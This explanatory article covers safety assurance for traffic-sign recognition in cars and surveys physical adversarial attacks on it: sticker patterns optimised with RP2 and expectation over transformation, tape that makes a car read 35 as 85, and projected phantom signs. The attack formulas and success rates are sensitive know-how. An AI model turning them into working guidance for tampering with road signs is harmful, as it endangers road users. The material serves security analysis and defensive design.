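# Assuring the Safety of Traffic-Sign Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles

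## How a car reads traffic signs and how the reading can fail

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) finds and reads road signs in a vehicle's camera images. It reached the market in 2008 with the Opel Insignia, which could read speed-limit signs, and is now common. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports direct evidence of a sign-reading camera at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States, based on the brands' websites and manuals.

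In many cars, traffic-sign recognition only informs the driver. A camera near the inside mirror scans the road and the dashboard displays the sign, as Menon (2026) describes in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*. Other cars brake or change speed based on the reading, and a driverless taxi has no one in the driving seat to notice a mistake. Mistakes happen because of fog, darkness or dirt, or because somebody has altered the sign. Assurance means showing, with evidence, that they are rare enough or harmless enough for a stated use. It depends heavily on the fact that a moving car takes hundreds of pictures of each sign, so a misreading in one need not decide what the car does. However, it is harder than it looks to establish how much protection the other pictures give.

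### From the camera to the brakes

A car approaching a stop sign at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a camera running at 30 frames per second, takes a picture every half metre, or about 400 over the last 200 metres. Most of these pictures show the sign poorly. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) reports that a sign 200 metres away can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels. The sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the same sign is 20 pixels wide at 100 metres and 40 at 50 metres. A car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 38 metres to stop, so it has to recognise the sign by the time it is about 50 pixels wide, before the camera takes its sharpest pictures.

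Each picture first goes to a detector, a neural network trained on hand-marked images to draw a rectangle, or bounding box, around anything that looks like a sign. A classifier then identifies the type of sign. Some networks, such as Branched YOLOv2, do both jobs in one pass, which saves time. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) points out that a detector can place the box correctly and still misidentify the sign.

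In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) describe Edge-TSR, a system they built for a small in-car computer. It uses separate networks to find signs and to name them. The first network detects sign-like regions and draws a box around each. The software widens each box by a fifth of its width on either side, adds the same margin above and below, then cuts out the region and scales it to a fixed size. The second network assigns a probability to each of 41 classes, for example 0.7 for "stop" and 0.2 for "no entry", and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The probabilities always add up to one, even when the region contains an advertisement, so a high probability does not prove that the region contains a sign.

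The car next has to link the box in this frame with the box in the last one before it can treat them as views of one physical sign. Tracking software does this by predicting where each box should appear next and matching the prediction with what the detector finds. General-purpose trackers model objects as moving across the image at a steady speed. That suits pedestrians, but a sign barely moves while it is far off, then grows quickly and leaves the view within a second or two. Lazar's team tested the effect on deliberately difficult driving scenes. Their detector alone found 73 percent of the signs, and 66 percent of its detections were correct. Two standard trackers raised the share of correct detections to 70 and 72 percent but lowered the share of signs found to 68 and 69 percent. With a tracker that also models acceleration and the rate at which it changes, the system found 74 percent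 of the signs, and 71 percent of its detections were correct. Linking frames therefore removed a fair number of false detections but recovered few missed signs, and it cannot recover a sign that the detector misses in every frame.

Once the frames are linked, the car can merge their readings into one decision, which engineers call temporal aggregation. The simplest method is a vote over the last few frames. Edge-TSR adds label locking, which fixes the label after enough consistent, confident readings and changes it only if strong contrary evidence arrives. Some production cars also store a detected sign and its position until they have driven past it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. All of these methods help against intermittent errors. If a bump in the road blurs one frame, for example, the vote discards that reading. They don't help when fog or a sticker on the sign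 causes the same misreading in frame after frame, and label locking can then hold the wrong label in place.

A correctly read sign may not apply to the car. A stop sign may face a side road, for example, or face away from the car. Lazar and colleagues therefore compare each sign's position with lane geometry from a map, drop signs that lie outside the drivable area or more than 100 metres ahead, and use a further classifier to check whether the instruction applies to the car's own path. At 30 metres per second, a car has about 3.3 seconds to react to a sign 100 metres ahead. A map can also include stop signs, which gives the car a second source that rain and darkness do not affect. But maps go out of date, and roadworks crews put up temporary signs that maps may not include. The designers therefore have to decide in advance what the car does when the map and camera disagree. The cautious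 rule is to stop whenever either source shows a stop sign, though this causes some needless stops.

In the last step, the planning software receives the distance to a stop line and decides when and how hard to brake.

### With a driver and without one

A driver-assistance system can include all of these steps and still depend on a person. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* uses the forward cameras and GPS data to slow the car to a stop when the driver has switched on cruise control or Autosteer, the company's steering assistant. Tesla describes it in the manual as a beta feature. The company warns that even the newest map data lacks some stop signs, so the function depends heavily on the cameras, and that the car may ignore an intersection outside the cameras' view. The driver must be ready to brake as the final check on the reading, so how often the car runs a stop sign depends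 on the driver as well as the camera's error rate.

Driverless cars lose that check, but their builders add others. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, maps an area down to its stop signs and kerbs before it operates there, then matches the map with live sensor data to work out the car's position. The map also includes stop signs that face vehicles on crossing roads, so the software can react early if one of those vehicles approaches too fast to stop (Waymo, 2020). Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, helps with false signs, and Waymo (2021) gives the examples of a stop sign reflected in a shop window and one in an advertisement on the back of a bus. According to Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*, its fifth-generation cameras can identify a stop sign more than 500 metres away. These are a company's descriptions of its design, not test results,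 but they show why a sticker that fools a camera network in a laboratory need not fool a whole vehicle.

### Accidents of nature and attacks

A natural perturbation is an unintended change in the image, such as fog in front of a stop sign, a low sun behind it, a branch across it or years of fading. An adversarial perturbation is a change made deliberately to cause a wrong reading, such as a pattern of stickers on the same sign. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "adversarial example" for an input that stays close to the original but changes the model's prediction. People typically still recognise the altered stop sign, so they are unlikely to remove it.

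Attacks differ in the error they aim to cause. A hiding attack stops the detector from finding a real sign, for instance with a printed patch on a stop sign, so the classifier has no box to classify. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that isn't there. For example, a poster on a wall can make it report a stop sign on an open road, and the car may brake in front of the traffic behind it. In a misclassification attack, the detector finds the stop sign but the classifier labels it as something else, perhaps a speed limit. Hiding a sign from a detector is generally harder than confusing a classifier. The detector examines many overlapping boxes at several scales, as NIST notes, and the attacker has to defeat every box that would have caught the sign.

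The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the aim. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model, including its internal weights, and can calculate which change to a stop sign disrupts recognition the most. Few criminals will have this access for a production car, but researchers use white-box attacks to estimate the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker downloads a public sign detector, designs a sticker that defeats it, puts the printed sticker on a stop sign and drives the target car past. The method relies on the fact that different networks tend to make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues chose it for their tests of production cars because the makers keep the software closed.

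### How a small change flips the label

Write the picture of the sign as a list x of n pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The attacker replaces it with

x′ = x + η, where |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The bound on the right, abbreviated ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, means that no single value may change by more than ε. If ε is small enough, a person won't notice the changes.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why this can be enough, starting with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x. Suppose a positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "speed limit". The perturbation η changes the score by w·η. An attacker who knows the weights sets η = −ε·sign(w), which shifts every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score. The total drop is ε·m·n,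 where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values.

For example, a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels has n = 6,912 values. Suppose m is 0.05 and ε is 2/255, which is two steps on the usual brightness scale. The score then drops by 2.7, so a sign that scored +2 falls to −0.7 and gets the wrong label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect grows with the square root of n and is about 0.03 here.

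Neural networks are more complicated, but over short distances many of them behave in a nearly linear way. The attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which measures how the network's error J responds to each pixel value:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. Goodfellow's team tried this on handwritten digits with a large ε of 0.25. One network misread 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Two networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misread 86.2 and 90.4 percent of the adversarial ones. These percentages do not carry over to cars, because digits are much simpler than street scenes. The difference between random and chosen noise matters for assurance, because a classifier that copes with grainy night-time images may be hardly any better at resisting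 an attacker.

A sticker exceeds this bound because it changes a small part of the image a great deal and leaves the rest unchanged, so designers of physical attacks limit the area changed instead of ε. The pattern also has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, so they optimise it over many simulated views at once, a technique known as expectation over transformation. This makes voting across frames less effective, because a pattern that works from most viewpoints will tend to cause misreadings in most of the frames the car could have used to correct itself.

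### What a benchmark score measures

The best-known test for sign classifiers is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of video they recorded on German roads in 2010, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They cut out the signs and kept 51,840 images in 43 classes, taken from just over 1,700 physical signs. In the 2011 competition, an ensemble of neural networks labelled 99.46 percent of the 12,630 test images correctly, while 32 human volunteers averaged 98.84 percent. A later network reached 99.71 percent, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB Results*.

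These results do not show that computers had solved sign reading more than ten years ago. The test images are crops in which the sign has already been located, and every sign belongs to one of 43 classes. The recordings come from daytime drives. The makers also discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images, or less than 1.2 seconds of labelled footage at 25 frames per second. This was sensible for a classification contest, but it removed signs that are visible only briefly between two lorries.

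GTSRB is also of little use for studying temporal aggregation, because the organisers shuffled the test images to stop contestants from working out which ones showed the same sign. The winning system misread about 68 images. More than 15 percent of its total error came from a single right-of-way sign, and it misread half of that sign's images because overexposure had washed out the yellow centre. These errors barely affect accuracy per image, but a car approaching that sign would have misread it in half the frames, and a majority vote across frames could have been right or wrong.

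Detectors need a different score because they can miss signs, report signs that are not there or put the box in the wrong place. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the hand-drawn box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all thresholds for one class of sign, and mAP is the mean over all classes. mAP@50 requires an overlap of at least 50 percent, while mAP@50:95 averages the results for ten minimum overlaps from 50 to 95 percent.

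The choice of test images can change this score a lot. Mishra and colleagues ran three recognition models that did well on selected still images on every frame of the videos those stills came from. mAP@50 fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, even though the camera, routes and weather were the same. Geography has a similar effect. After training on data from 14 European countries, the Qualcomm detector had an average precision of 0.55 on similar data and 0.38 on the company's recordings from more than 60 countries. Training on those recordings raised it to 0.65.

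mAP also doesn't give the probability that a car will run a stop sign. It scores boxes in individual frames, so missing a sign in a frame at 180 metres lowers the score as much as missing one at 40. Lazar and colleagues, whose project had an average precision of 0.65, also report that their complete pipeline missed 0.49 percent of the signs that human annotators had marked in over 2,500 hours of driving. The two figures come from different data and counting rules, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of combining frames.

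### Three causes of danger

A car may fail to stop at a stop sign because its equipment is faulty, because a function works as built but is not good enough, or because of an attack. The car industry has a separate standard for each cause (ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, respectively), and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Engineers are most familiar with equipment faults. Tesla lists a damaged or badly calibrated camera among the conditions that can impair its stop-sign function. Adding sensors introduces more possible faults. In an early design at Qualcomm, a lidar misalignment of less than one degree, or a timing error of milliseconds, was enough to keep the laser data from lining up with the sign in the camera image. Engineers can estimate how often parts fail and build in self-checks and spares.

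In the second case, the camera and software work as designed, but the sign is too faint in the fog or the network was trained on too few examples of its type. Tesla warns that its function is particularly unlikely to work as intended in heavy rain, snow or fog, and that it might not stop for temporary stop signs. A second identical camera helps little, because the same fog obscures its view. The evidence has to come from tests under the conditions the car will meet, in numbers that reflect how often it will meet them.

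Failure frequencies are much less useful against an attacker, who chooses the sign, the place and the weakness to exploit. A million uneventful encounters with stop signs provide almost no evidence that a car will correctly read one that someone has tampered with. Testers therefore have to search for the worst case. NIST asks them to assume an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, because researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed weaker tests.

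Any safety claim about these dangers has to be limited to the system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. An ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, by day and night, without snow. An owner's manual can warn a driver to watch for conditions that are too bad for the system, but a driverless car has to recognise them itself and then do something safe. A narrow ODD makes the claim easier to support. For example, a detector trained only on European data does not need to read Japanese signs if the car never leaves Europe. However, narrowing the ODD does not prevent attacks that use stickers on signs, because these work in fine weather too.

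A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the stop sign, its main claim might be that within its ODD the car will fail to stop no more than once in some very large number of encounters. Claims about faulty cameras, fog and stickers support the main claim, and test results support those claims. The argument can fail even when every test result is correct, because the results may not support the claims based on them. For example, a manufacturer might measure the error rate in single frames and raise it to the tenth power to get a tiny chance that ten frames in a row are all wrong. This calculation is valid only if an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next more likely, and the overexposed German sign is a counterexample to that assumption.

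## Stickers and posters on stop signs

The sun accidentally caused the same misreading of that German sign in frame after frame, and an attacker would like to do so on purpose. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether printed images could do this. The early adversarial examples were image files, which an attacker can use only after breaking into the car's computer. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed some, photographed the prints with phone cameras and found that a classifier still misread many of them. But they took the photographs close up and roughly straight on, while a car's camera passes a sign at changing distances and angles.

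The experiments that followed ran from 2017 to 2022 on networks that are now obsolete, so their success rates are only of historical interest. The method the attackers arrived at is still useful to know, and so are the ways they counted success, which differ enough to make their percentages hard to compare.

### A printed pattern in front of a moving camera

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's movement would protect it from altered signs. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped the signs out of 100 of the pictures and altered each crop with three standard methods. The target was YOLO, a detector that finds and names objects in one pass. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign.

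At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65 percent of the unaltered prints, but only 29 percent of those altered by the method that worked best at that distance. At 1.5 metres, it found 28 percent of the unaltered prints and 27 percent of the altered ones. Lu's team concluded that distance destroys the pattern. The 1.5-metre figures support this less than they seem to, because the detector also missed most of the unaltered prints, so the attack had few detections to prevent. One set of coarser patterns, designed for a classifier, also worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5. The team thought that each pattern works best within a certain range, which a moving car soon leaves.

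They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times while a camera behind the windscreen recorded two frames per second. On one drive, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but identified it correctly in the others. Otherwise, the altered and unaltered prints were recognised about equally well. They argued that a rolling majority vote over the frames would therefore be enough for the car to recognise the stop sign.

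This reasoning was sound for the attacks Lu and colleagues had tried, each of which was computed for a single picture of the sign. They left open whether someone could construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

### One pattern for many views

Two groups did so by changing what the computer optimises. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, used a method called expectation over transformation to design a pattern for a 3D-printed turtle. At every step, the software picked random distances, rotations, lighting and camera noise, and adjusted the pattern to fool the classifier on average across all of them. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, a standard classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and labelled it a turtle twice.

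Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to stop signs. Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for the pattern δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS(M·δ) + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* ) ]

The mask M is a grid of zeros and ones that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, since an attacker cannot alter the background. The first term penalises larger changes, and the weight λ sets the strength of that penalty. The second term, the non-printability score, increases when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

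In the third term, each xᵢ is a picture of the sign under particular conditions. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are synthetic variations on them. Tᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in that picture. The classifier f then labels the result, and J measures how far its output is from y\*, the label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45". E is the average over all the pictures.

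Averaging favours patterns that work everywhere. The usual measure of error is J = −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's label. A pattern that reaches p = 0.99 from 5 metres but 0.01 from 15 has an average error of 2.3. A pattern that reaches 0.6 at both distances has an average error of 0.5, so the algorithm selects it. With this second pattern, the attacker's label would also win a vote that it might lose with the first.

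Athalye's team found that an attack must make larger changes to work under a wider range of conditions. Patterns for road signs are therefore plainly visible, and Eykholt's team shaped theirs to look like graffiti so that people would ignore them.

### RP2 in the laboratory and on the road

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN recognised 17 types of American sign and labelled 91 percent of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on the German benchmark with American stop signs swapped in, labelled 95.7 percent correctly. Both attacks were white-box, meaning that they used knowledge of the classifier's internal workings. For the laboratory test, the team photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres), at angles of up to 60 degrees.

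LISA-CNN classified a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions. A second design, made to look like scrawled words, succeeded from 10 positions, and all five failures were at 10 feet or less. GTSRB-CNN classified a stop sign with stickers designed for that model as "speed limit 80" from 12 positions.

For the road test, the team filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. At a steady 20 miles per hour the approach takes 8.5 seconds, so a camera recording 30 frames per second would supply about 26 frames to classify. LISA-CNN gave the attacker's label in 84.8 percent of the sampled frames and GTSRB-CNN in 87.5 percent. With a full-size printed poster over the sign, LISA-CNN gave the attacker's label in every frame.

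The attack success rate fell from 100 percent in the laboratory to 84.8 percent on the road for one classifier, and rose from 80 to 87.5 percent for the other. Neither difference is reliable. A pattern that worked 84.8 percent of the time would still have about a one in twelve chance of succeeding in all 15 laboratory tests. The distances also differed, since the car started more than six times as far from the sign as the furthest laboratory position.

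The larger weakness was that the researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier, whereas a car has to find the sign first. When they cropped the pictures more loosely at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the stickers produced the intended label in 70 percent of cases for LISA-CNN and 60 percent for GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still misclassified the sign in 90 percent of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100 percent.

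### The dispute moves to detectors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, focused on the cropping. They ran the RP2 pictures and videos through YOLO and through Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions and then labels them. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The team published no detection rates and considered the effect too obvious to need a significance test.

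Lu and colleagues' explanation was that cropping the sign neatly and scaling it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle before classification. A detector's boxes are loose and shift from frame to frame, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing. A detector also uses the sign's surroundings, which the crop removes. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet built a physical sign that defeated a detector, not that detectors were immune.

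Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had themselves made a stop sign that often evaded detection. They optimised patterns over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching a stop sign. Three designs reliably defeated Faster R-CNN when inserted digitally into video. When printed and stuck to a real sign, the two milder designs had little effect. The third, which changed the sign drastically, cut detection to 78 of 209 frames, while the detector found an ordinary stop sign nearby in 151 of 205. The ordinary sign was smaller and therefore harder to detect, so the real effect was probably larger. Patterns confined to a small area, as a sticker would be, worked only occasionally even in digital tests.

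Stickers followed in 2018. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to YOLO v2, which divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each. To hide the sign, the attacker has to get past all 1,805 boxes, so the team replaced J with the highest probability of "stop sign" in any of them:

J = max P(stop sign in box b of cell s), taken over all s and b.

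If this maximum falls below the detection threshold, the detector no longer reports the sign. The team also moved and rotated the sign at random within the scene during the calculation, because their first patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved in the image.

The researchers filmed a stop sign as they approached it from 30 feet away, stopping when it left the picture. With two rectangular stickers on the sign, YOLO v2 missed it in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85 percent) and 146 of 230 outdoors (63.5 percent). A poster over the whole sign caused misses at about the same rate indoors and at a higher rate outdoors (72.5 percent). These figures include any frames in which the detector would also have missed a clean sign. In a black-box transfer test of the sticker attack, Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 58.9 percent of frames indoors and 18.9 percent outdoors.

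By this point, both sides assumed that a car would base its decision on a majority of frames, and disagreed only about whether most frames would be right. Lu's team expected them to be. Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that most were wrong in their videos, but acknowledged that they had tested a detector alone and not a complete control system. The videos are also limited because they start only 30 feet from the sign. A car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop within that distance only from about 27 km/h or less. A faster car would need to read the sign from farther away, and the videos can't show whether it would.

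*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises the more practical objection that an attacker can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down with far less effort and expertise. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because stop signs blow over in the wind and some junctions lack the sign they should have. This is a good argument about attacks that hide a sign, and a car with an accurate map of stop signs may handle a bag and a sticker equally well. The argument is weaker for other attacks, because a car prepared for missing signs is not thereby prepared for a stop sign that it reads as a speed limit, or for one that it detects where none exists. People are also more likely to report a sign with a bag over it than one with some graffiti.

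### Longer range and video

*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended the range to 25 metres, from which a car travelling at up to about 44 km/h can brake gently to a stop. The attack, usually called SIB after the paper's title, targeted YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN with stickers covering 20 to 25 percent of the sign. Zhao and colleagues changed the optimisation mainly by disturbing the network's intermediate layers as well as its final output, and by placing the sign in realistic street scenes instead of on random backgrounds. For YOLO v3, viewed from straight ahead, the realistic scenes raised the share of frames in which the hiding attack worked from 31 to 53 percent, and disturbing the intermediate layers raised it to 60 percent.

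Detectors rely on context, so an attack's success depends on the sign's surroundings. One pattern prevented YOLO v3 from detecting a stop sign on a pole in 92.4 percent of frames indoors and 53 percent outdoors. Without the pole, it succeeded in 76.6 percent of outdoor frames. Testing with a bare sign in a laboratory corridor therefore makes an attack look much stronger than it would be at a junction.

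For appearing attacks, the team nested one pattern inside another. The whole poster works from far away, where it covers few pixels, and its centre works from close up. This addresses the limitation Lu's team had relied on, that a single pattern works best at one distance.

Zhao and colleagues measured success as the share of video frames in which the attack worked. They filmed from a moving car with a phone and ran the detector on the recordings. At 30 km/h, the hiding attack worked in 72 percent of frames on a straight road and 60 percent on a left turn at a crossroads. The appearing attack worked in 76 and 78 percent, respectively. They also reported the success rate over each attack's best 100 consecutive frames, or about 3.3 seconds, to show whether enough successes could accumulate to cause a wrong decision. Outdoors, this rate was at least 93 percent for most of their sticker designs.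 For a hiding attack, though, the worst run matters more, because the car may need only a few correct detections in a row to recognize the sign.

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) designed an attack called FTE for streaming video. They added blur to the simulated conditions to imitate a shaking camera, and changes of resolution to imitate a sign that looks smaller from farther away. The target was YOLO v5, trained on Chinese road signs, and the main test object was a 40 km/h speed-limit sign instead of a stop sign. They tried hiding attacks, appearing attacks and two kinds of misclassification attack, one towards any wrong label and one towards "60".

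They counted successes more strictly than the 2018 sticker test did. A frame counted as a successful hiding attack only if the detector's confidence was above the threshold for the clean sign and below it for the altered one, so ordinary misses did not inflate the result. For misclassification, they counted only frames in which the detector read the clean sign correctly. In drives at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day, starting 30 metres away, the hiding attack worked in 96.5 percent of 824 frames. The two misclassification attacks worked in 90.5 and 92.9 percent, and the appearing attack in 60.5 percent. The hiding rate is higher than SIB's and the appearing rate is lower, but the tests used different networks and signs, so the figures don't show which method was better.

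The FTE patterns also transferred to four other detectors, but how well they worked depended on the attacker's aim. Hiding the sign worked in 71 to 98 percent of frames. Making it read "60" worked in 59 percent on Faster R-CNN, 46 and 2 percent on two others, and never on the fourth. Jia and colleagues note that removing a sign's features is easier than imitating those of another sign. All the networks were trained on the same images, which probably made transfer easier than it would be to a car whose training data the attacker does not know.

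They did test one such car, an unnamed new 2021 model. It could read only speed limits and displayed the limit after passing the sign. It displayed 40 after the clean sign, but not after the sign with the hiding pattern or the one with a misclassification pattern. Unlike the frame counts, this test showed what the whole system told the driver. But the team did not report how many runs it made, so the result gives no failure rate. Even three failures in three runs would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate as low as 37 percent.

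### The same sticker in every frame

A sticker stays on the sign for the whole approach. The frames differ in distance, angle, light and sharpness, but the attacker has already averaged over those conditions when designing the pattern. The third term of the RP2 objective effectively estimates how poorly the attack performs over a typical approach, so reducing it tends to raise the share of frames in which the attack succeeds. Multiple frames of the same sign therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. A pattern on the camera instead of the sign, as in *Adversarial camera stickers*, would appear in the frames of every sign the car passes.

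How much a vote still helps depends on how the frames in which the detector finds the sign are distributed, which a percentage does not show. SIB's result on the straight road at 30 km/h is an example. The car covers the 25 metres in 3 seconds, and a camera at 30 frames per second takes 90 pictures. If the attack works in 72 percent of them, the detector finds the sign in about 25. If those 25 were spread evenly, any ten frames would include about three detections, so a majority vote over ten would never report the sign, but a system that needed only one confident detection would act almost at once.

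Suppose instead that all 25 come at the end. They then cover the last 7 metres, and the vote changes in the sign's favour with about 5 metres left, but gentle braking from 30 km/h takes nearly 12 metres. The evidence fits this second pattern better. Zhao's team found that hiding worked better at long range than at short range throughout their road tests. When Lu's team filmed their most extreme sign against the sky, Faster R-CNN detected it in 14 of 55 distant frames and 48 of 51 near ones. If so, the sticker mainly delays recognition, and a correct reading in the last few frames may come too late to be useful.

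It is harder to delay a car's recognition of a sign if the car remembers the sign after one early detection. When Wang and colleagues retested the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks on production cars, most of them had no effect.

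## Speed-limit signs altered with tape and light

In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape about 5 centimetres long had made a production car read a 35 mph sign as 85. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had Tesla's first-generation driver-assistance hardware, with a camera and EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers.

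The team had started with computed stickers like those that Eykholt's group put on stop signs. The stickers made McAfee's own webcam-based classifier read a 35 as a 45. On the Teslas, four stickers almost immediately made the cars read an 85. The researchers then used fewer and fewer stickers, and a single piece of tape still worked, so the optimisation had contributed little. The camera was confusing a damaged 3 with an 8. A scrape or a streak of dirt might cause the same error, so the result is as relevant to worn signs as to attacks.

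McAfee describes the misreading as highly reproducible, but its post doesn't give the number of trials or the success rate, and refers readers to a separate test matrix. The post shows that the error was repeatable, but not how often a passing car would make it.

The misreading also affected the car's speed, because a driver could double-tap the control lever to set Tesla's adaptive cruise control to the limit the camera had read. After the camera read 85, the double tap made the car accelerate, and the tester braked well before it reached that speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs almost six times as much distance to brake from 85 mph as from 35 mph. The researchers told The Register (2020) that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake, and that collision avoidance might also help.

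McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports that Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware. Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too. A person could misread the digit but would hardly believe a limit of 85 mph on a suburban street, whereas the cruise control accepted it. McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear to make the error, though the team called this testing very limited. At that time, Tesla's newest cars no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read signs at all.

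### Signs made of light

A picture of a speed-limit sign projected onto a wall or shown on a screen has the same outline and digits as a real sign, so a detector trained only on real signs may well accept it as real. Researchers call such a picture a phantom. It is an appearing attack, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the network.

In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues tested an add-on windscreen camera that displays the speed limit and warns the driver but does not control the car. They drove a Renault Captur at about 25 km/h towards a screen showing a projected sign. The device detected signs from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. It accepted a black and white speed-limit sign as readily as one in the right colours, but rejected all seven wrong shapes tested. The spoofing worked at every hour of the day, but best in the evening and at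 night, when less daylight interfered with the projection.

The team also projected 21 numbers, most of which do not appear on real speed-limit signs. The device ignored 15 of them, read the number 5 correctly and misread the other five as familiar limits, such as 88 as 80 and 190 as 110. In a road test, first described in *MobilBye* (2019), the team projected a sign from a drone. The device displayed 90 km/h on a city road with a limit of 30, so it did not check whether the limit suited the road.

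A projection lasting 100 milliseconds, or three frames at 30 frames per second, was enough, while shorter ones failed. The researchers suspected that the camera's frame rate set this limit, but driver-assistance systems also deliberately wait before reacting. Moiseev (2021), in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, explains that a minimum duration keeps them from reacting to things like dirt on the lens.

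Tesla's Autopilot seems to have needed a longer flash than the Mobileye device. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED report from 2020 reposted by Ben-Gurion University, gives 0.42 seconds for reliable deception of the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device. However, the project page for *Phantom of the ADAS* gives an eighth of a second for the Tesla too. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into an advertisement for half a second and played it on a television with no real sign beside it. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The demonstration took place on a closed campus road and did not measure a success rate.

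### Half a second of light and a strip of tape

Suppose a camera takes 30 frames per second and the car accepts a sign only if the detector finds it in more than half of the last N frames. A flash that lasts k frames passes this test if

k > N/2.

At 30 frames per second, a flash lasting an eighth of a second fills about 4 frames, so a majority vote over ten frames would reject it. A half-second flash fills 15 frames, enough to win a vote over up to 29 frames. With N = 30, it falls one frame short of a majority. A real sign then needs 16 detections, which take just over half a second, or about 9 metres of driving at 60 km/h. That is a modest delay for a speed limit, which applies only from the sign onwards, though a sign that is visible only briefly might never be detected 16 times.

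The vote has to count empty frames as evidence against the sign. If the software votes only among frames in which it has detected something, a phantom flashed for four frames gets a unanimous result, and the software accepts it regardless of how many empty frames surround it.

An attacker who knows about the voting rule can also make the flash longer. The rule still helps because people can more easily notice a sign that stays on a billboard for a full second than one that appears for an eighth of a second, though it helps less if nobody in the car is watching the road.

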